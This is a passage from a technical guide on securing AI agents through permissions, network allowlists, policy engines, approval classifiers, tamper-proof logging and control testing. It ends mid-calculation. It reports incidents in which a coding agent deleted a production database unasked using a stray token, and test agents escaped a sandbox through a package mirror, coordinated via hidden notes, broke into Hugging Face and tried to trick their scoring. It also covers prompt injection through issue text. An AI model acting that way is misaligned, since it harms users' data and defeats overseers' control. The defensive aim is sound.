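| GitHub tool | api.github.com, for reading the public repository only | The issue and its comments are there | The text may contain hostile instructions |
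| Agent | The package mirror, for downloads only | The tests need libraries | An approved library may be malicious, or the mirror may have a flaw |

The model proxy must discard any key that the agent supplies. Otherwise a stranger could put their own key in an issue and have the agent send files to their account with the same provider. The mirror is also a risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment through a flaw in a package mirror.

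The list leaves out GitHub's "defaults" bundle, which covers certificates, Ubuntu, Microsoft sources and common package mirrors. GitHub's guide lists the bundle as required, but a job whose tools are already installed may well run without it. The engineer can test this by running the job on a few old issues.

Strict mode may reject the mirror's address. GitHub Next's *Configuring network access* gives an internal package registry as a typical reason to add a custom site, but GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about whether strict mode accepts custom sites. *Network Permissions* shows them as allowed, while the *Network Configuration Guide* says that strict mode rejects them and must be turned off. Turning it off would also remove the ban on write permissions for the agent, and a mirror does not justify that. If the compiler rejects the address, the organisation can install the libraries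 before the agent starts, using only setup commands that a maintainer has accepted. The agent then runs without a mirror, and a person handles the few fixes that need a new library.

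## Checking and approving individual actions

An agent that can reach only a few permitted services can still send one of them a destructive request. On AWS, for example, the ModifyDBInstance permission lets a role give a database more memory. It also lets the role set the retention period for the database's automatic backups to zero days, which deletes the existing backups. Granting the permission allows both requests, so a program or a person has to check what each request would change to allow the first and refuse the second.

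### Sorting actions by impact and reversibility

An action should get more checking the more harm it could do and the harder it would be to undo. The example organisation could sort its agents' actions like this.

| Class | Actions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Reading the issue and the public code, running tests in the sandbox | They change nothing outside a container that GitHub soon destroys |
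| Checked by rule | Commenting on the issue that started the job, adding a label from a fixed list, opening a pull request, restarting a staging service | Somebody can reverse them in minutes, and a program can check the target and the number |
| Approved by a person | Merging code, deploying to production, restarting a production service, publishing a patch written with the private library | Customers may notice, or the disclosure is permanent |
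| Forbidden | Deleting production data or backups, changing permissions, branch rules or logs | Neither triage nor the login fix needs them, and some would disable the other checks |

A rule is enough for the triage agent's comments only because that agent reads nothing private, since deleting a comment does not undo a disclosure. The rule also needs a limit on how many issues the agent can close, because closing one by mistake is trivial but closing 500 would take somebody a day to sort out. "Forbidden" means that the agent's identities lack the permission and that no approval can add it. An engineer who has to delete a production database does so under their own login.

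The platforms' own action categories are too broad for deciding which actions need approval. Parkinson and colleagues note that AWS classifies every action as List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management. The Write category includes both adding memory and deleting the backups.

### Progent

A policy engine is a program between the agent and its tools that checks each call against a set of rules. The program that checks GitHub's staged writes is a simple policy engine with fixed rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an engine whose rules change with the task. Each rule names a tool, says whether to allow or forbid it, and sets conditions on the arguments. For example, a rule could allow the restart tool only if the environment is "staging". Progent applies the forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. When a call is blocked,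 the agent gets an error message with the reason and can try something else.

Nobody can write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model writes them. It drafts the first policy from the user's request alone, before the agent has read any untrusted text, and proposes updates as the agent learns more. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

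*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that it allows nothing the old policy did not. An SMT solver, a program that can prove statements about logical formulas, checks this. Any other update needs approval.

In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list includes posting a summary on Slack, so the model requests access to Slack, and later narrows it to messages addressed to the user. Another email then contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction also misleads the model that writes the policy, the solver detects that sending email would require a new permission, and an approver can refuse it.

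On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection in tasks such as banking and travel, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. People wrote very few rules for AgentDojo, allowing harmless read-only tools in general, and none for ASB.

However, the approver in these tests was set to accept every expansion, so the solver's check prevented nothing. Most of the protection came from the model's first policy, which on its own reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. This review took little work because only 6% of updates were expansions.

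*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct hand-written policies, and that hostile tool results may cause a policy update to loosen them. The solver addresses the second problem only if the approver rejects harmful expansions of the agent's permissions. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task needs, such as hiding a flaw in a login fix.

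### Rules about where information came from

Progent evaluates a tool call by its name and arguments. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which also takes into account what the agent has read. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to every program on a system. It keeps a graph of how information has moved between users, agents, tools and databases. Each tool has labels, such as how sensitive its effects are and whether its output may contain hostile text. One rule blocks any write of moderate or high sensitivity that follows unfiltered text from outside. Ji and colleagues wrote the rules themselves. A model drafted the labels, and people corrected them.

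SEAgent stopped every attack on two benchmarks. On one of them, AgentDojo, 39.14% of attacks had succeeded against an unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on different tasks, from the API-Bank benchmark. The average share of correct tool calls fell from 72.97% to 68.29%, which they call modest, but for tasks with two tools it fell much more, from 74.39% to 50.00%. Part of that larger drop probably comes from SEAgent's memory component, which clears the agent's context between requests. In a test without this component, the share for two-tool tasks fell only from 79.27% to 71.34%, and the share for other tasks rose slightly.

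The rule about outside text would interfere with triage in the running example, because every job starts with a stranger's issue. The organisation would have to label comments and pull requests as low in sensitivity, or have SEAgent ask a person instead of refusing. The same rule caused the two false alarms in the API-Bank tests, where an agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which seems unwise for a site that anyone can edit.

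SEAgent allows any call that no rule covers, the opposite of Progent's default. Ji and colleagues also assume that agents exceed their task only when somebody attacks them, so their rules aren't designed for agents' own mistakes.

### Rules with no model involved

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) argues that one unpredictable component cannot reliably control another, and its control system uses only ordinary code. The rules, all written by people, consist of five permission tiers, from read-only to unrestricted, and a list of forbidden command patterns taken from past attacks on software suppliers. The system also does not close a phase of work until it has a record of the required reviews.

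Madatha tested the system with 10 altered files, 15 agent definitions that asked for too many tools and 20 forbidden commands, and it caught all of them. As Madatha says, this only confirms that the detectors match inputs built to match them. Madatha reports no attack success rate or measure of lost usefulness. The patterns check a command's text, so they have the same weakness as a list of permitted commands. Several of the seven coding tools the system supports enforce few or no permissions while the agent runs.

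| | Progent | SEAgent | Madatha's control plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that people wrote | A few general ones | All | All |
| What a model wrote | The rules for each task and their updates | A first draft of the labels | Nothing |
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo | 39.9% before, 1.0% after | 39.14% before, 0% after | Not measured |
| Loss of usefulness | Little or none | 4.7 percentage points on average, 24.4 on two-tool tasks | Not measured |

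Madatha examined 6,145 agent configuration files in public repositories and found permission limits in fewer than 1%, compared with a third of GitHub Actions workflows. Madatha calls the figure for agent files indicative, because the program that searched for the limits was unreliable.

### Controls at GitHub and AWS

A policy engine checks only the calls that pass through it. GitHub and AWS check every request they receive, so their own rules still apply when an agent bypasses the engine.

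A protected branch accepts changes only through a pull request that meets set conditions. For the code that deploys to production, the example organisation should require passing tests and approval from a code owner, someone the repository lists as responsible for those files. It should also set GitHub to discard the approval when new edits arrive, because otherwise an attacker could get harmless code approved and then add malicious code. GitHub's older type of branch rule exempts administrators by default.

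Two gaps in pull request approval are easy to miss. The first is a GitHub setting that lets Actions jobs both open and approve pull requests. The organisation needs it so that the job token can open the agent's pull requests, but it means that another job could approve a stranger's pull request. Requiring approval from a code owner prevents this, because the job is not a code owner. The second gap arises when an engineer asks the agent for a fix and then approves it. GitHub records the agent as the author, so the approval can look like an independent review even though only one person was involved.

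In GitHub, a deployment environment is a target such as production, with its own secrets and rules. A job that deploys there must wait for one of the required reviewers to approve it before it receives the secrets. The organisation can allow only the protected branch to deploy to the environment. On AWS, the deployment role's trust policy can require GitHub's signed token to name the production environment, so a job that leaves out the environment to avoid the review cannot assume the role.

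Deletion locks protect individual resources. With deletion protection on, AWS won't delete a database until somebody turns the protection off. This stops a single mistaken call, but it is much weaker against an agent that reads the error message and then removes the lock with ModifyDBInstance. The lock also doesn't prevent anyone from emptying the database's tables.

An organisation-wide deny rule, which AWS calls a service control policy, is harder to get around. An administrator attaches it to an account, and no permission granted inside that account can override it. The example organisation could use one to stop every role except an emergency role from deleting databases or turning off logs. However, these policies don't affect the management account, which a company uses to administer its other accounts, so they would do nothing if the organisation runs its product there. Staging and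 production also share an account, so the policy would need conditions, such as tags on each database, to tell them apart.

### What a person can judge

Reviewers need enough information to judge the action they are approving. A request to "run the cleanup script" doesn't provide enough. A useful request includes the operation, the exact target, the environment, how much data it affects, how to undo it, and whose issue started the job. As with a temporary elevation, these facts must come from the system's records, not from the agent.

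Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. The difference suggests that people pay more attention to one decision about a whole piece of work than to a long series of small ones, although a plan also contains more to object to than a single command.

Most of the 97% were probably harmless commands, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so engineers guarding their own database might do better. Fatigue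 is only part of the explanation, since about five in six testers did not refuse the command even early in a session.

The number of approval requests is the easiest problem to fix. Suppose the triage agent handles 50 issues a day and makes 20 tool calls for each. At ten seconds a call, a reviewer would need nearly three hours to approve all 1,000. If only merges need approval, the reviewer makes at most 50 decisions and can spend the time reading the code.

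Sometimes the reviewer cannot assess the change. A product manager who has never written a database migration can check only whether the agent's description sounds reasonable, so their approval mostly determines who is blamed if the migration goes wrong. The request should go to someone responsible for the system it would change, and that person should refuse it if they can't say what it would do. If nobody answers in time, the approval system should refuse the request.

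### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic addresses these habits with auto mode, in which a second model answers most of the prompts. Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans since August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. Tools that only read or search run without a check. Edits inside the project also run without a check, because version control can reverse them. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the action.

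The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision on each action, then reasons at length only about those it flags. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive, or tool results, where most hostile text arrives. More than 20 default rules cover actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, disabling logs and deploying directly to production. The classifier is supposed to interpret consent narrowly, so a request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise deleting them from the shared repository.

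| Test | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Attempts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the tool bearable to use but increases the number of misses. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

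Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%), far more than the testers did. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm the user had not asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and a model did the grading.

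*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside test, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had. It used tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the target or the possible damage was not. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions in a set of 128 scenarios. The test was ambiguous by design, so 81% isn't the rate to expect in ordinary work. But part of the cause is a real gap, since edits inside the project never reach the classifier. In a repository of Terraform files, such an edit may delete a database when the pipeline applies it, and restoring the file from version control won't recover the data.

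Auto mode is therefore a good replacement for prompts that people approve without reading, but a poor one for the last two rows of the organisation's table. Anthropic largely agrees, and still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. A customer in its *Running auto mode in production* switches out of auto mode to work on live infrastructure. Nobody is there to take over an unattended job such as triage, so Claude Code stops after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

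### PocketOS

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's detailed account, and Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives a detailed account from Railway, the cloud provider.

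The coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging when it found that a credential did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent the deletion request to Railway. The volume held the production database. Railway's web dashboard would have delayed the deletion for 48 hours, but its API carried it out immediately.

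PocketOS also lost access to the backups stored on that volume, and the newest copy it could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the data.

When asked to explain the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Because this explanation was written afterwards, it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. It does show that the agent had been told not to take destructive steps without a request, and that this instruction did not prevent the deletion.

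Crane created the token to manage web domains and says Railway offered no way to limit it. Abdelwahab replies that Railway has tokens restricted to one workspace, or to one project and environment, but concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. A token restricted to staging would have prevented the deletion, but one for managing production domains might still have allowed it, because neither account mentions a project token limited to one kind of operation.

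The loss would not have happened if the token had lacked permission to delete production volumes, if it had been kept off the agent's machine, or if an egress allowlist had excluded Railway's API. A policy engine that checks only named tools might have missed the request because the agent sent it as a shell command. A human reviewer could easily have missed it too, since the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits and didn't mention production.

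Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or answering a text message. An agent can type a name, so only the text message would help, and only if it listed what the volume contains. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API. With that delay, this deletion would have been reversible whichever token the agent had used, unless the same token could also end the delay early.

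### Backups the agent cannot delete

PocketOS's backups failed because the request that deleted the data also removed access to the backups. As Crane puts it, "Real backups live in a different blast radius." A credential that can delete the original should not be able to delete the copy, directly or by changing a setting. On AWS, a role with the ModifyDBInstance permission breaks this rule for automatic backups because it can delete them by changing a setting.

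The example organisation should copy its database every day to a separate cloud account that no agent can use. The production account may add copies there but not remove them. AWS can also lock the copies for a fixed period, and in the strictest mode not even an administrator can delete them early. The organisation should keep the encryption key in the backup account too, because deleting it would make every copy unreadable.

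An organisation that makes daily backups can still lose up to a day of data, and it needs to practise restoring them. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one in July, and that backups restored only part of the data. The organisation also needs to limit read access to the backups, since each one contains the whole customer database.

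## Logging model calls, tool calls and changes

A team can restore a deleted database from a backup, but it needs a log to find out what deleted the database and what else the same agent did. Microsoft describes investigations that stall because the logs record which tool an agent called but not who authorised the call or under what role. A useful log records what happened, under which identity, on whose authority, prompted by what input, and with what effect.

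### One complete record

Suppose the triage agent finds a bug whose diagnosis requires error logs. A maintainer approves log access for that issue, which starts a separate diagnosis job. The agent in that job can use a log tool to fetch staging errors and can post one comment on the public issue. The tool runs in its own container and removes private details from its output, so the organisation treats that output as safe to publish. This is an invented record of one call to the tool.

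| Field | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 December 2026, 14:03:10 UTC | What happened |
| Action | Read the login service's staging errors from the last 10 minutes | What happened |
| Result | Allowed and completed, 3 errors returned | What happened |
| Agent | Diagnosis agent, workflow version 4f2c9e, with the name and version of its model | Under which identity |
| Role | staging-log-reader, session run-5512 | Under which identity |
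| Scope | Reading files in the staging error folder | Under which identity |
| Approval | Dana, a maintainer, for issue 812 only | On whose authority |
| Input | Issue 812, with a saved copy and its hash | Prompted by what |
| Effect | One file read, nothing changed | With what effect |
| Identifiers | Run 5512, model call m-07, tool call t-04, AWS request 7KQ2 | Links to other records |

Most of these fields are on Microsoft's list. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard from an open-source project, adds the agent's version and has separate fields for the model a program requested and the model that generated the response. An investigator needs both because a new model can change what an agent does with the same tools, as happened with Clinton's incident agent.

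The record of what changed has to come from the system that made the change. For example, GitHub's comment tool only stages a comment, so a log of tool calls alone would include comments that a later check blocked.

The input field shows what the model had read before the call, but doesn't prove what caused it. Running the job again without the issue might not show whether the issue was the cause, since the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say an agent can act differently on identical prompts. The log needs its own copy of the issue's text because a stranger can edit the issue after the agent has read it.

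### Joining the records with identifiers

No single system can fill in the whole record. Correlation identifiers, which are labels that several systems write into their logs, let an investigator put it together. In the example, they work as follows:

1. GitHub gives the job a run number, 5512. The model proxy, tool gateway and firewall for that job attach it to everything they log.
2. The model proxy labels a model call m-07. The model's response asks for staging errors and gives that request its own identifier, t-04.
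3. The agent's program passes the request to the tool gateway, which logs t-04 with the arguments and the result.
4. The log tool assumes its AWS role under the session name "run-5512" and fetches the file. AWS writes that name into its audit entry and returns a request number, 7KQ2, which the gateway adds to its own record.
5. The firewall logs a connection from the log tool's container to AWS. The connection is encrypted, so the firewall cannot read any identifier inside it, and the investigator has to match the container, destination and time.

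Programs outside the agent's container should assign the run number and session name. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could label its requests with another job's number. The agent's program passes along the call ID t-04 in step 3, so an investigator should check that this call appears in the model's responses. If the gateway recorded a call that appears in none of those responses, some other program in the sandbox probably made it.

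Vendors provide some of these links. When an agent signs in to AWS's MCP server through OAuth, AWS includes an identifier in later API calls that can be traced back to the sign-in. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), each of the agent's commits (saved sets of edits) names Copilot as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, and links to the session's log.

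### What each system records and misses

| Point of capture | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model proxy | Text sent to the model, and its responses | Whether a requested action took place, and what programs in the sandbox did |
| Tool gateway | Each tool call, its arguments and its result | Shell commands, and tools that bypass the gateway |
| Firewall | Each destination, allowed or refused | The contents of encrypted connections |
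| Sandbox | Programs started and files opened | Anything outside the sandbox, and possibly whatever an attacker inside it hides |
| Repository | Changes, and the account and token behind them | Why the agent made them, and many reads |
| Cloud provider | Requests to the cloud's API, with the role and session | The agent's reasons, and queries inside a database |

AWS's audit service, CloudTrail, does not record reads of stored files unless an administrator turns that on. Without this setting, the AWS entry in step 4 would not exist.

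GitHub records agentic workflows at the first four of these points. Its proxy logs metadata about model calls, and a monitor in the agent's container logs sensitive actions such as reading environment variables. GitHub's *Artifacts* lists the resulting files, which include the prompt that started the agent and everything the write jobs created. The firewall's files include its rules for that run, so an investigator can see which sites the agent could have contacted. GitHub's *Auditing Workflows* documents a command that combines the files into one report.

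GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists the token's permissions and a hash of the token as fields in a log entry. The log never contains the token itself, but someone who finds a leaked token can hash it and search the log for everything that used it. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes additional fields that mark the actor as an agent and identify the session and the person who started it. The security company Cantina points out that the audit log omits prompts that people send to Copilot on their own computers. According to GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026), enterprises can now send prompts, responses and tool calls to an outside log collector.

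An empty search result doesn't prove that nothing happened. For example, GitHub warns that a script silently gets no data if it looks for token counts in the wrong archive.

### The agent's own account and its reasoning

An agent's description of what it did is not evidence, because an attacker may have dictated it and even an honest description may be wrong about why the agent acted. Microsoft calls a log "useless for forensics" if it contains only the model's response. GitHub does not accept token counts from the agent's own environment as sufficient evidence that a run exceeded its budget.

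The agent's own account is still useful to compare with system logs, and the six agencies recommend using several independent monitors to do this. If an agent reports that all the tests passed but the sandbox has no record of a test run, somebody should investigate.

Many models also write out reasoning before they act, and a log can keep it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, concludes that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. Visible reasoning is therefore becoming a less reliable basis for oversight. It is still worth keeping for leads, since a line such as "the issue asks for the full error text" could save an investigator hours. But investigators should not clear an agent because its reasoning looks innocent if its tool calls look wrong.

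### Storing logs where the agent cannot change them

The six agencies advise isolating agents so that they can't write to logs, and requiring a person's approval before any logs are deleted. Their patching agent had neither restriction and deleted the firewall logs.

GitHub's log files need more protection than they get by default. The agent's job uploads its log files when it ends, so an attacker who broke out of the container could alter them before the upload. They stay in the repository, where anyone with write permission can delete them. If the repository is public, anyone with a GitHub account can download them, including the prompts. That is acceptable for the triage agent, which reads only public text, but a job that reads anything private should run in a private repository.

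A safer arrangement sends each record to a separate AWS account while the job is still running:

- The logging account has its own administrators, and no agent or deployment role can use it.
- The model proxy, tool gateway and firewall each have an identity that can add files there but cannot read, replace or delete them. The agent has no such identity.
- A storage lock like the one on the backups protects every file for a fixed period.
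- Every hour, CloudTrail signs a list of its new log files and their hashes. Each list includes the hash of the previous one, so a missing or altered file breaks the chain.

Append-only storage protects records only after they arrive. An attacker who takes over the tool gateway could add false records or stop sending real ones, so the organisation should raise an alert when a job runs and no records arrive. An administrator of the main account could also turn off CloudTrail, unless an organisation-wide deny rule forbids it.

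### Volume, secrets and retention

Storing logs of model calls costs little. GitHub's documentation has a sample record of a run with five model calls. The largest input was 224,000 tokens, but the inputs add up to 874,000 because each call sends most of the earlier text again. At about four characters per token, that is 3.5 MB. If the organisation handled 50 issues of this size a day, it would collect about 64 GB a year. Storing that much on AWS costs less than two dollars a month. Keeping repeated text only once would cut the volume to roughly a quarter.

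Finding the important entries is harder because agents' logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, with much that is irrelevant to oversight, according to the six agencies. GitHub's documentation suggests having another agent read the audit results and report problems, and one of its sample workflows gives that agent permission to write issues. A hostile instruction could reach the second agent through the log. Giving that agent GitHub's compact log is safer because it contains each tool's name, timing and outcome and the size of each request, but none of the text.

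A complete log of prompts contains everything the agents have read, which can include source code, customers' email addresses and passwords. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends that programs not record instructions, inputs or outputs by default, citing storage costs, regulation and the need for different access rules. This protects privacy, but an organisation that follows the recommendation can't investigate a prompt injection, because its log won't contain the injected text.

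For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference to it in the main record. The example organisation could let all its engineers search the main records but let only two people open the content. A program should mask known secrets before the content is stored. If each job's content is encrypted with its own key, the organisation can make it unreadable by destroying the key when somebody has a right to have their data deleted, even though the storage lock keeps the file.

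GitHub's audit log shows agents' activity for 180 days. That would have been too short for Anthropic's fourth incident, which Anthropic found about seven months later. It also needed the transcripts to find the incident, so keeping only the main records for a long time isn't enough. The organisation can keep the triage agent's prompts for years because they contain only public text. For jobs that read error logs, it has to weigh the possibility of a late discovery against the risk of holding personal data, and might choose a year.

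### Authorised actions that look normal

In the six agencies' procurement example, the audit log looked legitimate and so delayed detection. Every entry said "allowed", which was true.

Comparing runs can reveal some of these cases. GitHub's audit command takes one run as a baseline and reports new destinations, connections that changed between allowed and refused, and changes in tool use. If the triage agent has contacted the same three addresses in 200 runs and then tries a fourth, somebody should check why. This comparison would not detect a hijacked agent that used its usual tools to post a comment of ordinary length containing a password. Catching that would require a content check that recognised the password. Somebody also has to respond to alerts in time. In OpenAI's July incident, missed and delayed alerts prevented a timely response.

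### Reconstructing a leak

Suppose that on 30 November an engineer updates the log tool, and the new version returns full error messages by mistake. At 16:40 the next day, an employee notices the staging database's password in a public comment on issue 812. The employee deletes the comment and changes the password, then works backwards through the records.

| Record | What it shows | What leads to the next record |
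|---|---|---|
| Repository | A write job posted the comment at 14:05 | Run 5512 |
| Tool gateway, call t-05 | The agent had requested exactly that text | Model call m-08 |
| Model proxy, call m-08 | The password was in the model's input, in the result of an earlier tool call | Tool call t-04 |
| Tool gateway, call t-04 | The log tool returned three full messages, one of which contained the password | AWS request 7KQ2 |
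| AWS audit entry | The staging-log-reader role read one file, in session run-5512 | Model call m-07, from the record of t-04 |
| Model proxy, call m-07 | The issue asked for "the complete error text" before the agent called the log tool | |

The organisation can answer all five questions from these records. The agent published a password, using a role that could only read staging logs. Dana had approved that access for this issue. The stranger's request probably prompted the comment, though the stranger may have been innocently trying to help with debugging. The effect was one public comment, visible for 2 hours and 35 minutes. Nobody can tell who read it, so the organisation has to assume somebody copied the password.

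The records also help rule out other activity. The AWS logs contain no other entries for session run-5512, and the firewall logged no unexpected destinations. The absence of other AWS entries is good evidence only because the organisation had turned on logging for file reads.

Suppose the log tool had used the on-call staff's shared credentials, as in the original set-up, with one session name for everybody. AWS's log shows 14 file reads under that name during the afternoon, including two customer files from production. Request 7KQ2 matches the gateway's record, so that read was the agent's. The other 13 could have come from engineers, or from a hijacked agent that had copied the credentials and bypassed the gateway, so the organisation can't establish whether the agent read customer data. If the agent had used a separate role, even reads made with copied credentials would have been logged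 under the name "run-5512".

In AWS's agent service, CloudTrail shows a shared role but not the person whose request triggered the action, according to the access-management company Teleport. This gap is probably common, since most organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey could not clearly tell agents' actions from people's. AWS has introduced two labels that let administrators set different rules for requests through its MCP server, but someone with a copied credential can bypass that server. If that happened, the organisation would have to ask every on-call engineer what they had opened at the time, and treat any read that nobody remembered as a possible breach of customer data.

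## Testing the controls and responding to a compromise

The example organisation now has permissions, a sandbox, network rules, approvals and logs, but nobody has checked that they work. Anthropic failed to notice an open internet connection in tests that were supposed to be offline. An engineer can catch many such mistakes by attacking the set-up from the agent's position.

### A script in the agent's place

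The test extends the earlier network check to the other controls. It replaces the agent with a short, harmless script that has the same access and tries actions the agent must be unable to take. An agent might decline to try them, and the test would then pass without checking the controls. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

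Each attempt needs a target that the organisation can afford to lose, in case the control fails.

| The script attempts to | Pass |
|---|---|
| Read a marker file in a private test repository | GitHub refuses |
| Find a marker credential that another step of the same job uses | The marker is not on the disk, in the environment variables or in any process the script can inspect |
| Push an edit to the public repository | GitHub refuses, and the branch is unchanged |
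| Request 50 comments where the limit is one | The write program posts none |
| Delete a throwaway database in the production account | AWS refuses, and the database still exists |
| Delete a test record from the logs | The storage refuses, and the record still exists |
| Contact a web server that the organisation owns, and look up a made-up name in its domain | Neither the web server nor the name server receives anything |
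| Read the public repository and request one comment on a test issue | Both succeed |

As in the network check, the engineer should confirm each refusal in the target's own records. The permitted requests in the last row have to succeed. When a refusal should raise an alert, the test passes only if the alert arrives.

One control can hide a fault in another. When the network is closed, the deletion request never reaches AWS, so its failure doesn't show whether the cloud role's permissions would have blocked it. The engineer should repeat the attempt from a machine that can reach AWS, using the log tool's role.

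The quick network checks run before every job. The full set should run every night and after any change to a workflow, role, tool, network rule or runner image. OpenAI explains that a schedule is necessary because gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. A new model doesn't change the script's results, but it may find a route the script's author never considered. It is therefore also useful to have a capable model try to get out occasionally, as long as the test runs in a copy of the set-up with no real data or credentials.

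### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether agents can find and exploit software flaws. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran itself and that could fetch packages from outside. The agents used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to send their own requests to the internet.

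| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | In training runs, left each other notes in the package service and used it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed some of this, but the leaders of the July response did not know how much it mattered |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the package service and scanned the internal network | On-call staff received an alert, traced the scanning to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not need to stop |
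| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service | Responders found the administrator access, took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again by a new route | Had resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Did not know |
| 19 July | Took over a cluster (a group of connected machines) at OpenAI | Received an alert about unusual use of identities and began stopping the evaluations |

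OpenAI connected its investigation to Hugging Face's on 20 July and announced this the next day. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that examined the incident at OpenAI's request, identified about 1,200 agents that used the improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

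Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion before anyone had identified its source. A language model that sorts the company's security alerts helped detect the intrusion. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions. The agents opened five customer datasets that appeared related to the test and read some records of search queries. OpenAI says they also downloaded four private code repositories.

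Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR and Redwood instead concluded that the agents could already produce the solutions and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could trick it.

Many of OpenAI's workloads shared one credential for the package service. The agents could write their first notes without exploiting a flaw, because the credential let them write to a service they were supposed to use only for downloads. They later exploited a flaw to turn the credential into administrator access. Separate read-only credentials for each workload would have made both steps harder and shown which workload was responsible. Hugging Face had a similar weakness. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the IT firm noze, reports that a configuration error gave one shared account administrator rights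 across several clusters.

The early alerts reached people, who let the work continue, possibly because scanning a network looked normal for a hacking test. Repairs on 5 and 6 July removed the shared credential from new workloads and closed the routes OpenAI knew about. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, but a failed attempt shows only that one route is closed, and agents succeeded about 35 hours later.

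Critics blame the environment's design, while OpenAI emphasises that the flaws were unknown. In Booth (2026), *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says that access to a package service meant the environment was never truly sealed. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026), a security engineer's analysis, similarly objects that every supposedly isolated agent could reach one shared component with network access. The critics have the better case, because OpenAI could have seen how much depended on that service, even though it could not have known about the particular flaws.

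### How layers fail together

Suppose a sandbox, a firewall and a monitor each fail in one attack out of ten. If their failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

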